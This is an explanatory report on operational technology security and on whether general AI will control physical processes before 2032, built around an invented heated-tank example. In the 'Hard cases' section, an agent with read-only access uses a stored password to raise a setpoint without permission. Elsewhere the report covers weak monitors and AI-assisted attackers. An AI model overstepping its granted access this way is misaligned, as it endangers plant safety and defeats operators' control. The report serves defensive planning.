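# Will general AI control physical systems soon, and how should security planners prepare?

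## How computers control physical processes

A cyber-physical system is a physical process together with the computers that measure it and act on it. Examples include power grids, water works, refineries, assembly lines, aircraft and the heating in an office block. Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control such processes operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) that handles a company's email and accounts. A fault in an OT program can have direct physical effects, such as opening a valve, while a fault in an IT program usually results in wrong data.

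### The control loop

The basic unit of operational technology (OT) is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes its parts. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target value (the setpoint) and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, applies the command to the process, and the sensor then measures the result. This is called closed-loop control because the output feeds back into the input. In open-loop control, the equipment follows settings fixed in advance, and in manual mode, a person controls the process.

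The running example is an invented factory that keeps a tank of liquid hot with an electric heater. The setpoint is 80 °C, and an emergency trip cuts the power at 95 °C. The controller runs its loop every 100 milliseconds. At full power, the heater can raise the temperature by at most 0.5 °C per second.

The tank's controller would probably be a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer whose program the owner can change. A common method for a job like this is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Call the error *e*: the setpoint minus the measured temperature. In each pass the controller sets the heater power *u* by a short sum:

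*u* = *Kp* × *e* + *Ki* × (running total of *e* × cycle time) + *Kd* × (change in *e* since the last pass ÷ cycle time)

Suppose the tank has cooled to 78 °C, so that *e* is 2 degrees, and *Kp* is 20 percent of full power per degree. The first term is then 40 percent of full power. The second term grows when a small error persists, and the third depends on how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the loop by choosing three numbers, *Kp*, *Ki* and *Kd*, called gains. If the gains are too high, the temperature swings back and forth around 80 °C, and if they are too low, the tank recovers slowly after someone tops it up with cold liquid. The controller does not learn, and its arithmetic is simple enough for a pocket calculator.

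### Deadlines and inertia

One pass through reading, computing and commanding is called a scan cycle. In *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues put the usual rate at 1 to 500 cycles per second, though later in the chapter they allow up to 1,000. The tank, at 10 cycles per second, is towards the slow end of that range. Loops higher up in a plant can be slower. In one of NIST's examples, a control centre collects data from its remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds.

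Each cycle has a deadline, because a late command acts on a process whose state has already changed. According to NIST, OT can tolerate modest throughput but not high delay or jitter, which is variation in the delay. Engineers call a system hard real-time if a missed deadline counts as a system failure. Mertoguno, in *Security, Resilience and Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Physical Systems*, gives the example of a controller that must guarantee an output every 10 milliseconds, the rate of the inner control loop of a Boeing 747. A 1 GHz processor runs ten million clock cycles in that time, which is plenty for a PID calculation, but guaranteeing that every output arrives on time is harder. A program that nearly always answers in 2 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 is unusable in that loop, however good its average response time.

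Physical inertia gives control systems some room for error. Matter takes time to heat up, speed up or change course, and Mertoguno and colleagues point out that a large tanker needs minutes to turn. Engineers usually choose a scan cycle one or two orders of magnitude faster than the machinery it governs, so one or two bad cycles barely affect the process. In the tank, 100 milliseconds of full heating adds 0.05 °C. If the heater sticks at full power while the tank is at 80 °C, the temperature needs at least 30 seconds, or 300 scan cycles, to reach the trip. But that time depends on the state of the process when the fault begins, and from 94 °C the tank would reach the trip in 2 seconds.

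Designers can use that slack. In simplified form, Mertoguno's condition for a backup controller is that the time to detect a failure plus the time to recover must be shorter than the longest loss of control the process can tolerate. He also reports a laboratory test at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, with a vacuum gripper holding a puck. The test team launched a synthetic attack on the gripper's PLCs, a protected backup PLC took over, and the gripper kept working throughout. This was a small demonstration, and Mertoguno warns that an attacker who keeps sending the malicious input keeps triggering recovery, until inertia no longer covers the gaps in control.

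### Why secrecy comes last

Office IT security gives high priority to keeping data confidential. In OT, NIST ranks safety first, followed by integrity (nobody has altered the data or commands) and availability (the system keeps running), and then confidentiality. An attacker who learns that the tank is at 80 °C has learned very little, and the reading is out of date within a minute. But if the attacker makes the sensor report 60 °C, the controller will heat a tank that is already hot, even though its program is working correctly.

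Mertoguno and colleagues likewise argue that stolen information can help an intruder plan an attack but cannot by itself change how a plant behaves. To do that, the intruder must feed the controller false inputs or take it over. Secrecy still has some value, since a recipe or a network diagram is worth stealing, and NIST counts lost intellectual property among the concerns of OT operators.

This ranking changes which protections are practical. Restarting a machine to install a security fix is routine in an office but may halt production in a continuous process, and NIST notes that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Encryption adds delay, which some devices cannot tolerate. Many sensors and actuators also cannot prove their identity, so a controller has little way to tell a true reading from a forged one.

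### The Purdue levels

Plants contain many loops, and the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University developed in the early 1990s, is the usual way to describe how they fit together. The table follows the version in *The Purdue Model*, which Mathezer published for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The last column shows where the invented tank fits in the model.

| Level | Typical example | In the tank's factory |
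|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | A sensor | The thermometer and the heater's switch |
| 1: local controllers | A PLC | The PLC that runs the 100 ms loop |
| 2: local supervisory | An operator's screen for one process | The screen where an operator can change the 80 °C setpoint |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | A historian, which is a database of past readings | Years of tank temperatures |
| 4: business networks | An office workstation | The production planner's computer |
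| 5: enterprise networks | A corporate email server | Head office's email |

Levels 0 and 1 carry out direct control, which commands the equipment in every cycle. Supervisory control, at levels 2 and 3, changes setpoints or operating modes and leaves the cycle-by-cycle commands to the simpler controller below. The boundary between OT and IT lies between levels 3 and 4. Operators once protected it with an air gap, meaning no connection between the two sides. Most now connect the two because the business wants live data for billing and planning, and filter the traffic through firewalls and a buffer network. Garton (2019), in *Purdue Model Framework for Industrial Control Systems & Cybersecurity Segmentation*, labels that buffer level 3.5 and notes that the original model did not have it.

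The Purdue model is still the common reference, although Mathezer stresses that its researchers were not designing a security scheme, and specialists disagree about whether it still fits plants that send sensor data straight to the cloud. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts uses of AI by Purdue level. Mathezer's best argument for keeping the model is that it shows how devices at lower levels have more power over the process and fewer defences of their own, so they depend on the network around them. That dependence is also a weakness because, as Mertoguno and colleagues argue, barriers between network segments do little against malicious input that starts inside the local network. They want defences in the controllers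 as well.

### Safety systems and old equipment

The trip at 95 °C uses separate equipment from the loop that holds the tank at 80 °C. This equipment, called a safety instrumented system, has its own sensors, logic and final element, such as a switch or valve. Its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. In the tank, a second thermometer feeds a separate logic unit that can cut the heater's supply.

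The trip protects the process because it is separate from the control loop. If the two shared a thermometer, one failed or forged reading could defeat both. NIST describes older safety systems as physically and logically separate from the rest of the plant, with no network link, while some modern ones communicate with the control system or even share a single device with it. This integration makes useful data easier to access, but it can also give an intruder a path from one system to the other. Garton warned in 2019 of malware that attacks safety systems.

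Much of this equipment is old and will stay in use for years. NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years "and sometimes longer", against three to five years for IT. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives 15 to 30 years. Jaycor's *An Elephant in the Industrial Control Room?*, a vendor's blog post, gives 15 to 95 years for the components of water and wastewater plants and attributes the range to the American Society of Civil Engineers. That range is second-hand and presumably includes pipes and basins, so it is a poor guide to the life of electronics. A PLC that the tank's owner installs in 2026 would last until between 2036 and 2041 on NIST's range, or until 2056 on the upper figure in the teaching notes.

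Owners have decent reasons to wait. Some equipment has passed costly certification for shock, vibration or electrical interference, as Mertoguno explains, and a replacement would have to pass again. Any change needs testing and a planned outage, and sometimes only one vendor can support the system. Owners can't always add modern protection to existing equipment, because many controllers have just enough memory and processing power for their original task. At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *The Gates Are Open* (2024), one speaker described vulnerabilities in legacy systems that would take massive investment to fix. So a plant's owner tends to depend for a long time on the assumptions designers held when the equipment was bought, including those about AI.

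### Where AI could enter

Four AI terms overlap but mean different things. Narrow AI is a system trained for one task or process, such as a model that has learned from the tank's records to predict its temperature. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, handles many kinds of task, though not necessarily as well as people do. An AI agent is a model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, such as reading a log, editing a program and loading it onto a device. A general-purpose model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it act. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of work, though forecasts define it differently.

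The most limited use of a general-purpose model in the tank's factory is advising the operator. The model might read the historian and suggest that scale on the heater is causing a slow drift in temperature. It doesn't need write access, the ability to send commands or setpoints to a controller, and a bad suggestion does harm only if a person acts on it.

Narrow AI is well suited to tuning the loop. The model uses data on how the tank responds to propose new values for *Kp*, *Ki* and *Kd*, while the PLC keeps doing the same small calculation ten times a second. Poor values can make the temperature swing, so an engineer might test the proposed ones in a simulation first.

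An agent with write access could also change the setpoint, for example by lowering it to 78 °C when electricity is expensive. This is supervisory control, and the agent does not have to meet the 100-millisecond deadline because the PLC runs the control cycles. But if the agent mistakenly changed the setpoint to 94 °C, the PLC would still drive the temperature towards that value, one degree below the trip point.

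Writing the controller's program is the easiest use of a language model to underrate. The model may take minutes to write the code, which is far too slow to run the control loop itself. But once someone loads the code onto the PLC, it determines every command in every cycle, even if the model has been switched off. An error in a branch that handles a rare condition, such as a broken thermometer, might go unnoticed for years until that condition arises.

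AI can also replace the PID sum and compute the heater command directly. Narrow AI systems already do this kind of work in other machines. Mertoguno describes today's robots and robotic vehicles as relying heavily on machine learning for low-level control. AI's role is more limited in factories and utilities, where CISA and its partners find predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models typically higher up, in the business networks.

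The owner could put an AGI in any of these positions, and its effect on the tank would depend heavily on which one. With read-only access to the historian, it could affect the heater only through the people it advised or by finding a way around the restriction. By contrast, a crude narrow model that replaced the PLC would command the heater ten times a second.

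## What the assumption claims

The late-arrival assumption is that AGI will not be available for cyber-physical control in the near term, meaning the five years to the end of 2031. If it is right, the engineer who buys a PLC for the tank in 2026 can plan only for AI that does one job, such as predicting the temperature. She does not need to consider what a system with the skills of a whole engineering team could do to the heater.

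For AGI to be "available", it would have to exist and be good enough at running equipment, and somebody would have to connect it. Two planners can both accept the assumption but disagree about which condition is most likely to fail, so evidence that changes one planner's mind may not change the other's.

### How it enters security design

The assumption can shape a design without anyone writing it down. Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues never mention AGI in *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, a chapter they submitted in 2024, when the US government asked for research ideas on making cyber-physical systems resilient. They treat AI as a useful component with a known weakness. They describe neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, as "statistical machinery" that learns correlations from examples, cannot completely capture cause and effect, and will sometimes be wrong.

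How much an error matters depends on what the authors call statistical utility. An application has it if people can tolerate occasional mistakes, as long as these stay below some frequency and average performance stays acceptable. A model that forecasts tomorrow's electricity use for the tank has statistical utility, because a bad forecast costs a little money. The emergency trip at 95 °C does not, because a single missed trip could cause the accident. For such applications, the authors require an error detector and an exception handler around the network.

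They expect future systems to be hybrids, in which neural networks handle statistical problems and conventional logic handles the rest. Their example is a Google language model that, in 2023, began writing and running small programs to do arithmetic instead of guessing the answer. Mertoguno draws a similar division in his slides. He expects machine learning to stay prominent in low-level control and to grow at the mission level, which covers tasks such as recognising obstacles, but he thinks critical functions there may need symbolic reasoning alongside it. He also asks, with evident doubt, whether statistics from very large data sets can reliably imitate logic.

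All this is sound advice about error, but weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. A system can be statistical, make mistakes and still be general, as people are. Mertoguno and colleagues grant that a statistical process can approximate a logical one, with some loss of efficiency or precision. Using their error detectors would be just as sensible with an AGI.

Their proposed method for detecting attacks shows the dependence on narrow AI more clearly. A controller's behaviour is periodic and predictable, so engineers can build a reference model of it and treat any large discrepancy as a sign of damage or intrusion. This works well for the tank's PID loop. It would work less well if a general system ran the heater and kept finding new, legitimate ways to save energy. The monitor would then either raise constant false alarms or need tolerances so wide that an intruder could go undetected.

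Other researchers who answered the same request also give AI a limited role. In NITRD's *Public Input on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan*, a collection from the US government's coordinating office for computing research, Alvaro Cardenas proposes two layers for rescuing a drone under attack. The lower layer uses conventional control theory. The upper layer is an AI agent that analyzes the camera feed, picks a roof to land on and explains its choice. Cardenas wants the agent to use common-sense reasoning, a fairly general skill, but he gives it only this one task and does not mention AGI either.

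Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, come much closer to stating the assumption outright. In the June 2025 revision, they argue that true AGI must be able to build and manipulate general models of the world, that language models have no such models, and that the ability is "not yet in sight". But they also call the timing of true AGI unknowable and concede that it could come in the near term. These remarks are in tension, because a planner who cannot know the date is no more justified in assuming a late one than an early one.

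In practice they focus on something nearer, which they call artificial fairly general intelligence, meaning systems good enough and cheap enough to displace human services even where humans are better. They write that such systems had developed remarkably fast in the six months since their first edition. So even this passage, which comes close to stating the assumption, is heavily hedged and covers only whether AGI will exist.

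### Which AGI?

Whether AGI exists by 2031 depends partly on how it is defined. OpenAI set out its definition in its 2018 charter. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a series of performance levels instead of a single threshold. The table uses the level they call Competent AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, used a stricter threshold in 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has one question about "weakly general" AI and another about the first general AI system.

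| Definition | What the system must do | Is physical skill required? |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield and Rushby | Match or beat people across a wide range of tasks, and eventually all | Eventually |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Not stated |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks | No |
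| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass set tests of language and mathematics, and master a video game | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Pass harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car | Yes |

The last column matters less for machinery than it seems to. Assembling a model car takes dexterity, but running the tank doesn't, because the factory already has the thermometer and the heater. An operator in the control room reads numbers from a screen and types in other numbers. A planner who waits for a robot to build the car could therefore miss a system that had been able to do the operator's job for years.

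A system could meet every definition of AGI in the table and still be unfit to replace the tank's PLC, because the definitions also leave out two of a control engineer's main concerns. None requires an answer within a fixed number of milliseconds, and none requires a failure rate anywhere near as low as safety engineering does.

### Five claims

Neither Mertoguno's group nor Bloomfield and Rushby set out the whole argument from late AGI to security design. Reconstructed, it has four stated steps and depends on a fifth that is easy to overlook:

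1. Existence: AGI will not exist by the end of 2031.
2. Capability: if it does exist, it will be too slow or too undependable to control equipment.
3. Connection: if it is capable, operators and regulators will still not connect it.
4. Design: engineers may therefore treat AI as narrow when they design protections.
5. Attackers: the people who attack plants will not have such systems either.

The existence, capability and connection claims are separate barriers, and any one of them is enough to keep AGI away from a plant's controls. The chance that all three fail is a product:

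P(AGI in control) = P(it exists) × P(it is capable, given that it exists) × P(someone connects it, given that it is capable)

If these three probabilities were 40, 50 and 20 percent, to use invented numbers, their product would be 4 percent. So the assumption is more likely to hold than a forecast about AGI alone, and a planner who thinks AGI is quite likely by 2031 can still accept it.

In Bloomfield and Rushby's argument, whether general AI will exist soon depends mainly on whether systems descended from language models can reason over models of the world. If they can, the main reason to expect a long wait no longer holds. Forecasters disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive, partly because they define it differently.

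The capability claim combines two objections, one about speed and one about dependability. They should be treated separately because speed is mainly an obstacle to direct control, while dependability also matters for supervisory control. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers of critical systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, and testing alone cannot establish a rate that low.

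They explain why with an example from Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million demands, and another has 100,000, each of which appears once in 100 billion. In both systems, a serious fault appears about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen essentially all the faults in the first system but only 1 percent of those in the second. If every pass of the tank's loop counts as a demand, a billion demands take a little over three years. Even if the engineers repaired every fault that appeared in that time, the second system would be almost as dangerous as before.

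This argument shows that nobody could prove an AGI controller was dependable enough, not that the controller would fail too often. A lack of proof stops only those owners and regulators who insist on proof, so much of the capability claim depends on the connection claim.

There are reasons to doubt that everyone will insist. Luis Garcia of the University of Utah, in his response to NITRD, points to high turnover and a shortage of skilled operators, and writes that using AI in their place "appears inevitable", particularly where a plant must run day and night. This is an informed opinion without figures to support it, and he wants strong safeguards around such systems. Bloomfield and Rushby expect companies to use fairly general AI in narrow applications instead of custom-built software. They also fear that as the models improve, developers will trust them more and remove the external checks.

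The operator may not be the one who decides to connect a general model to a plant's equipment. Mertoguno and colleagues note that car makers often start software updates themselves, with or without the owner's awareness. A vendor could add a general model to the equipment the same way, so the connection claim has to cover manufacturers and service contractors as well as the people in the control room.

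### Where the argument breaks

Even if no plant uses AGI before 2032, the design claim does not follow. General-purpose models that fall short of AGI can still handle many tasks, and an engineer who assumes that "no AGI" means "one model, one task" will overlook them.

The assumption also extends only to the end of 2031, so it covers between a third and a half of the new PLC's expected life of 10 to 15 years.

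The most serious gap concerns attackers. The capability and connection claims describe obstacles for someone who wants to run a plant properly. An intruder doesn't need a certificate or a regulator's consent. The intruder's AI doesn't need to meet the 100-millisecond deadline either, because it can prepare an attack over several weeks and leave behind a small program that runs fast enough. An attacker can also fail many times and try again, so an attack doesn't need the reliability of a controller, which has to work in practically every cycle. On the invented figures, the owner's chance of having AGI in control was 4 percent, but the chance that some attacker could use AGI might approach the full 40 percent.

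Without the attacker claim, "we will not use AGI" does not imply "we may design as if it did not exist". Bloomfield and Rushby come close to making this point. They argue that AGI would be no great threat to humanity on its own until it could form teams with shared goals, but they make an exception for AGI used by bad actors.

Existing defences depend on the claim about attackers more than they appear to. Mertoguno and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to cause major damage generally has to subvert many controllers at once, and that one or two uncoordinated attacks are unlikely to achieve it. The attacker has to send different malicious inputs to different types of controller in a coordinated way, which they call difficult in practice. Part of the difficulty is a shortage of skilled people to study each device and write an attack for it. Capable AI could do that work, and it might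 not need to be AGI.

Several respondents to NITRD predicted this in 2024, though without measurements to support their predictions. Meera Sridhar and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte warned that language models could help attackers find less visible routes and chain vulnerabilities together. A University of Florida group observed that the builders of today's pipelines, ports and water systems did not have AI-driven threats in mind. Some of the difficulty, however, has nothing to do with labour. Mertoguno's group recommend requiring multi-factor authentication before anyone can reload a controller's software, and an attacker who understands the device perfectly still needs the second factor.

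### Hard cases

The assumption also needs a clear definition of "control". A useful definition has to include the case where a general model writes the PLC's program and never interacts with the plant again. The PLC is then literally in control, but the model's choices determine every heater command. Dependability is less of an obstacle here than in live control because engineers can inspect the code before it runs. Mertoguno considers control software generally small enough for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification. He and his co-authors caution in their chapter that such proofs usually apply to a model of the program, which may differ from the code that runs on the machine.

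If the assumption covered only direct control, it would exclude a model that changes the setpoint every hour, even though that model determines how hot the tank gets. With 8,760 changes a year, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce a bad setpoint in most years. That might be acceptable if the bad setpoint is 78 °C, but not if it is 94 °C.

If the model loses its write access and instead advises an operator who types in whatever it recommends, the connection claim is still literally true, but the person adds only a short delay. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem in the military, where AI systems propose perhaps 100 targets a day and people once found 50 a year. Doctrine requires a human to approve each target, but the number of targets makes meaningful oversight difficult. In the factory, oversight depends on whether the operator would reject bad advice, which the owner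 could test by slipping a recommendation of 94 °C into a drill. If the operator enters it, the model is effectively in control.

The most awkward case is an agent that sends valid commands without permission. Suppose the owner gives an agent read-only access to the historian. While looking for data, the agent finds a stored password for the operator's screen and uses it to raise the setpoint to 90 °C. Nobody decided to connect the agent to the heater, but the PLC carries out the command because it is well formed and comes from an authorised account.

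Mertoguno and colleagues describe a defence called operation segmentation, which is useful here because it does not depend on who sent the command. Engineers divide a system's work into modes and list the commands that each mode allows. A ship in steaming mode, for instance, would reject a command to drop anchor, and its controllers would accept new software only in maintenance mode. The tank's PLC could likewise reject any setpoint above 85 °C outside a cleaning mode. It would then block the agent's 90 °C setpoint, but the agent could still do harm with a permitted one, perhaps by spoiling a batch that needs exactly 80 °C.

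To cover all four cases, the assumption must be that no AGI will determine what a physical process does before the end of 2031, whether through direct commands, setpoints, controller code or people who pass on its advice unchecked. It must include both authorised and unauthorised AGI, which makes the claim about attackers explicit, because an intruder's AGI is unauthorised.

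## How close general AI is, and when forecasters expect it

The first of the five claims is that AGI will not exist by the end of 2031. This is probably right according to one panel of AI experts, whose forecasts from spring 2026 imply roughly an 8 percent chance of AGI by then. But the same forecasts imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, when some equipment installed in the late 2020s will still be running. Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. Test results offer some support for both views, because current models do very well on long tasks that a computer can mark and much worse on tasks that call for judgement.

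### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with the right expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3 this was about 110 minutes. The figure measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon might need only five minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

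At that point the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update of 20 November, gives METR's latest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand but fit the earlier trend.

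The longest horizons are the least certain. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little to set an upper limit on its horizon, and Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, so the suite can measure longer horizons. But METR still says in the update's full title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

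A 50 percent success rate is a very low standard for anyone who runs equipment. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80 percent horizon, which can be far from the 50 percent one. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, puts the 50 percent horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the model's 80 percent horizon as only 3 hours 6 minutes.

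METR finds these horizons by fitting an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. In simplified form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Mythos Preview give a *b* of about 0.84. If the same curve also held at higher success rates, the model would reach 95 percent success only on tasks of half an hour or less, and 99 percent only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

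Those last two numbers are extrapolations. Marcus objects that METR's chart has no data at 95 or 99 percent, so nobody can use it to judge reliability. At the factory with the tank, a model that changed the setpoint every hour and was right 99 percent of the time would still make about 88 bad changes a year.

### Work without an answer key

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways the tasks in its original suite differ from real work: all are scored automatically, none involve other agents, and few have limited resources or penalties for mistakes. The last difference is probably the most important in a plant. A programming agent can run its code, see it fail and try again, but an operator who overheats a batch loses that batch.

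Models that failed most hour-long programming tasks in 2024 now complete many day-long ones. This is a real gain in a valuable skill, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. But the skill may not carry over to other work. Because AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to self-driving and to agents that operate ordinary computer programs, though the data for many of those tests were less robust.

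METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

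Data from inside AI companies also show uneven progress. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October figures suggest a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

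Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Monitoring a training run is the closest of these jobs to watching the tank, since both involve following readings and noticing when something goes wrong. However, engineers can usually restart a failed training run.

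*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique by the technology writer Naam, compares time horizons at 80 percent success. Naam gets about 9 minutes for Google's internal research tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, even after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart to current models are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

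Part of that gap exists because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. Even dividing the gap by the full ten would leave a factor of three or four, which is still large but would not change a forecast by decades.

METR has also compared agents with people on a research problem that has a clear score but no known answer. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model fastest, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the record-holding program of March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it.

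GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no progress that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people need about $2,500 for each 1 percent speedup, so $10,000 should have bought about 4 percent. Even the better agents were cheaper than people only on budgets up to about $3,300. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may well do better.

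AI has gone much further where a computer can check every step. In late November 2026, Zvi reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each line, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for such a claim, and even a confirmed proof would not show whether the same system could tell if an odd reading from the tank means a broken thermometer or a leak.

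### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

Most forecasts of early AGI rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of AI research and each generation of models arrives sooner than the last. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic to see whether this had begun. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as of October 2026 as it had been a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

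Some readers found this alarming. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. Naam is less convinced. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs can explain much of the acceleration. METR considered that explanation and ruled out extra computing power as the cause.

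Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. The finding also covers only one company and mainly tasks that are easy to measure. If the finding is right, forecasts based on the pace of earlier years will tend to be too late for programming and mathematics. They could also be too late for other human work if progress on checkable tasks carries over well, but results on METR's judgement tasks suggest that so far it carries over poorly.

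### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is especially useful to planners because it provides an exact definition of AGI and a range of forecast dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each desk job. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

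The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, builds mathematical models of AI development. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI agents take over programming in 2027 and then rapidly build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The Japanese columnist 一色 (2026) reports in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the group's December 2025 model put these dates about four years later. He attributes the change to limits on electricity, data-centre construction and chip supply.

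Simple extrapolation gives an even earlier date. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that the time horizon was growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and presents this as a sign that AGI is near. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind the recent gains uses a large share of computing power.

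| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, same survey | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project, as 一色 reports | December 2025 | AI that programs almost autonomously | May 2031 |
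| AI Futures Project, as 一色 reports | December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| *METR time horizons now 10x/year* | 2026 | AGI | Median of about three years |

Within a year, observers described the dates in the AI Futures Project's scenario as about four years too early and then as slightly too late. Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, a Bulgarian summary of an article in The Guardian, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic, Zvi judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario.

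### The case for a longer wait

Marcus has two objections besides reliability. He says METR's chart covers software tasks, which are only part of what general intelligence would involve. He also says much of the recent progress probably came from adding conventional tools, such as code interpreters and verification programs, rather than from larger neural networks. If so, spending more on larger networks may not continue the trend. The second objection is a weaker argument for a late date, because an owner worried about what AI might do to the tank has little reason to care whether the ability comes from the network or from the tools around it.

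In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that current models can't learn on the job as people do. AI companies pay for training exercises that teach a model to use a web browser or build a spreadsheet, skills that a new employee would pick up at work. He reasons that most of this effort would be pointless if the companies were close to a human-like learner.

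His clearest example is robotics. With very little training, a person can do useful work by operating existing robot hardware remotely. The hardware is therefore good enough, but AI still can't learn to use it as quickly as a person does. The same would apply in the tank's factory, where a new operator might learn in a few weeks that the thermometer reads slightly high after cleaning. If a model can't retain such lessons, someone would need to write each one down or retrain it.

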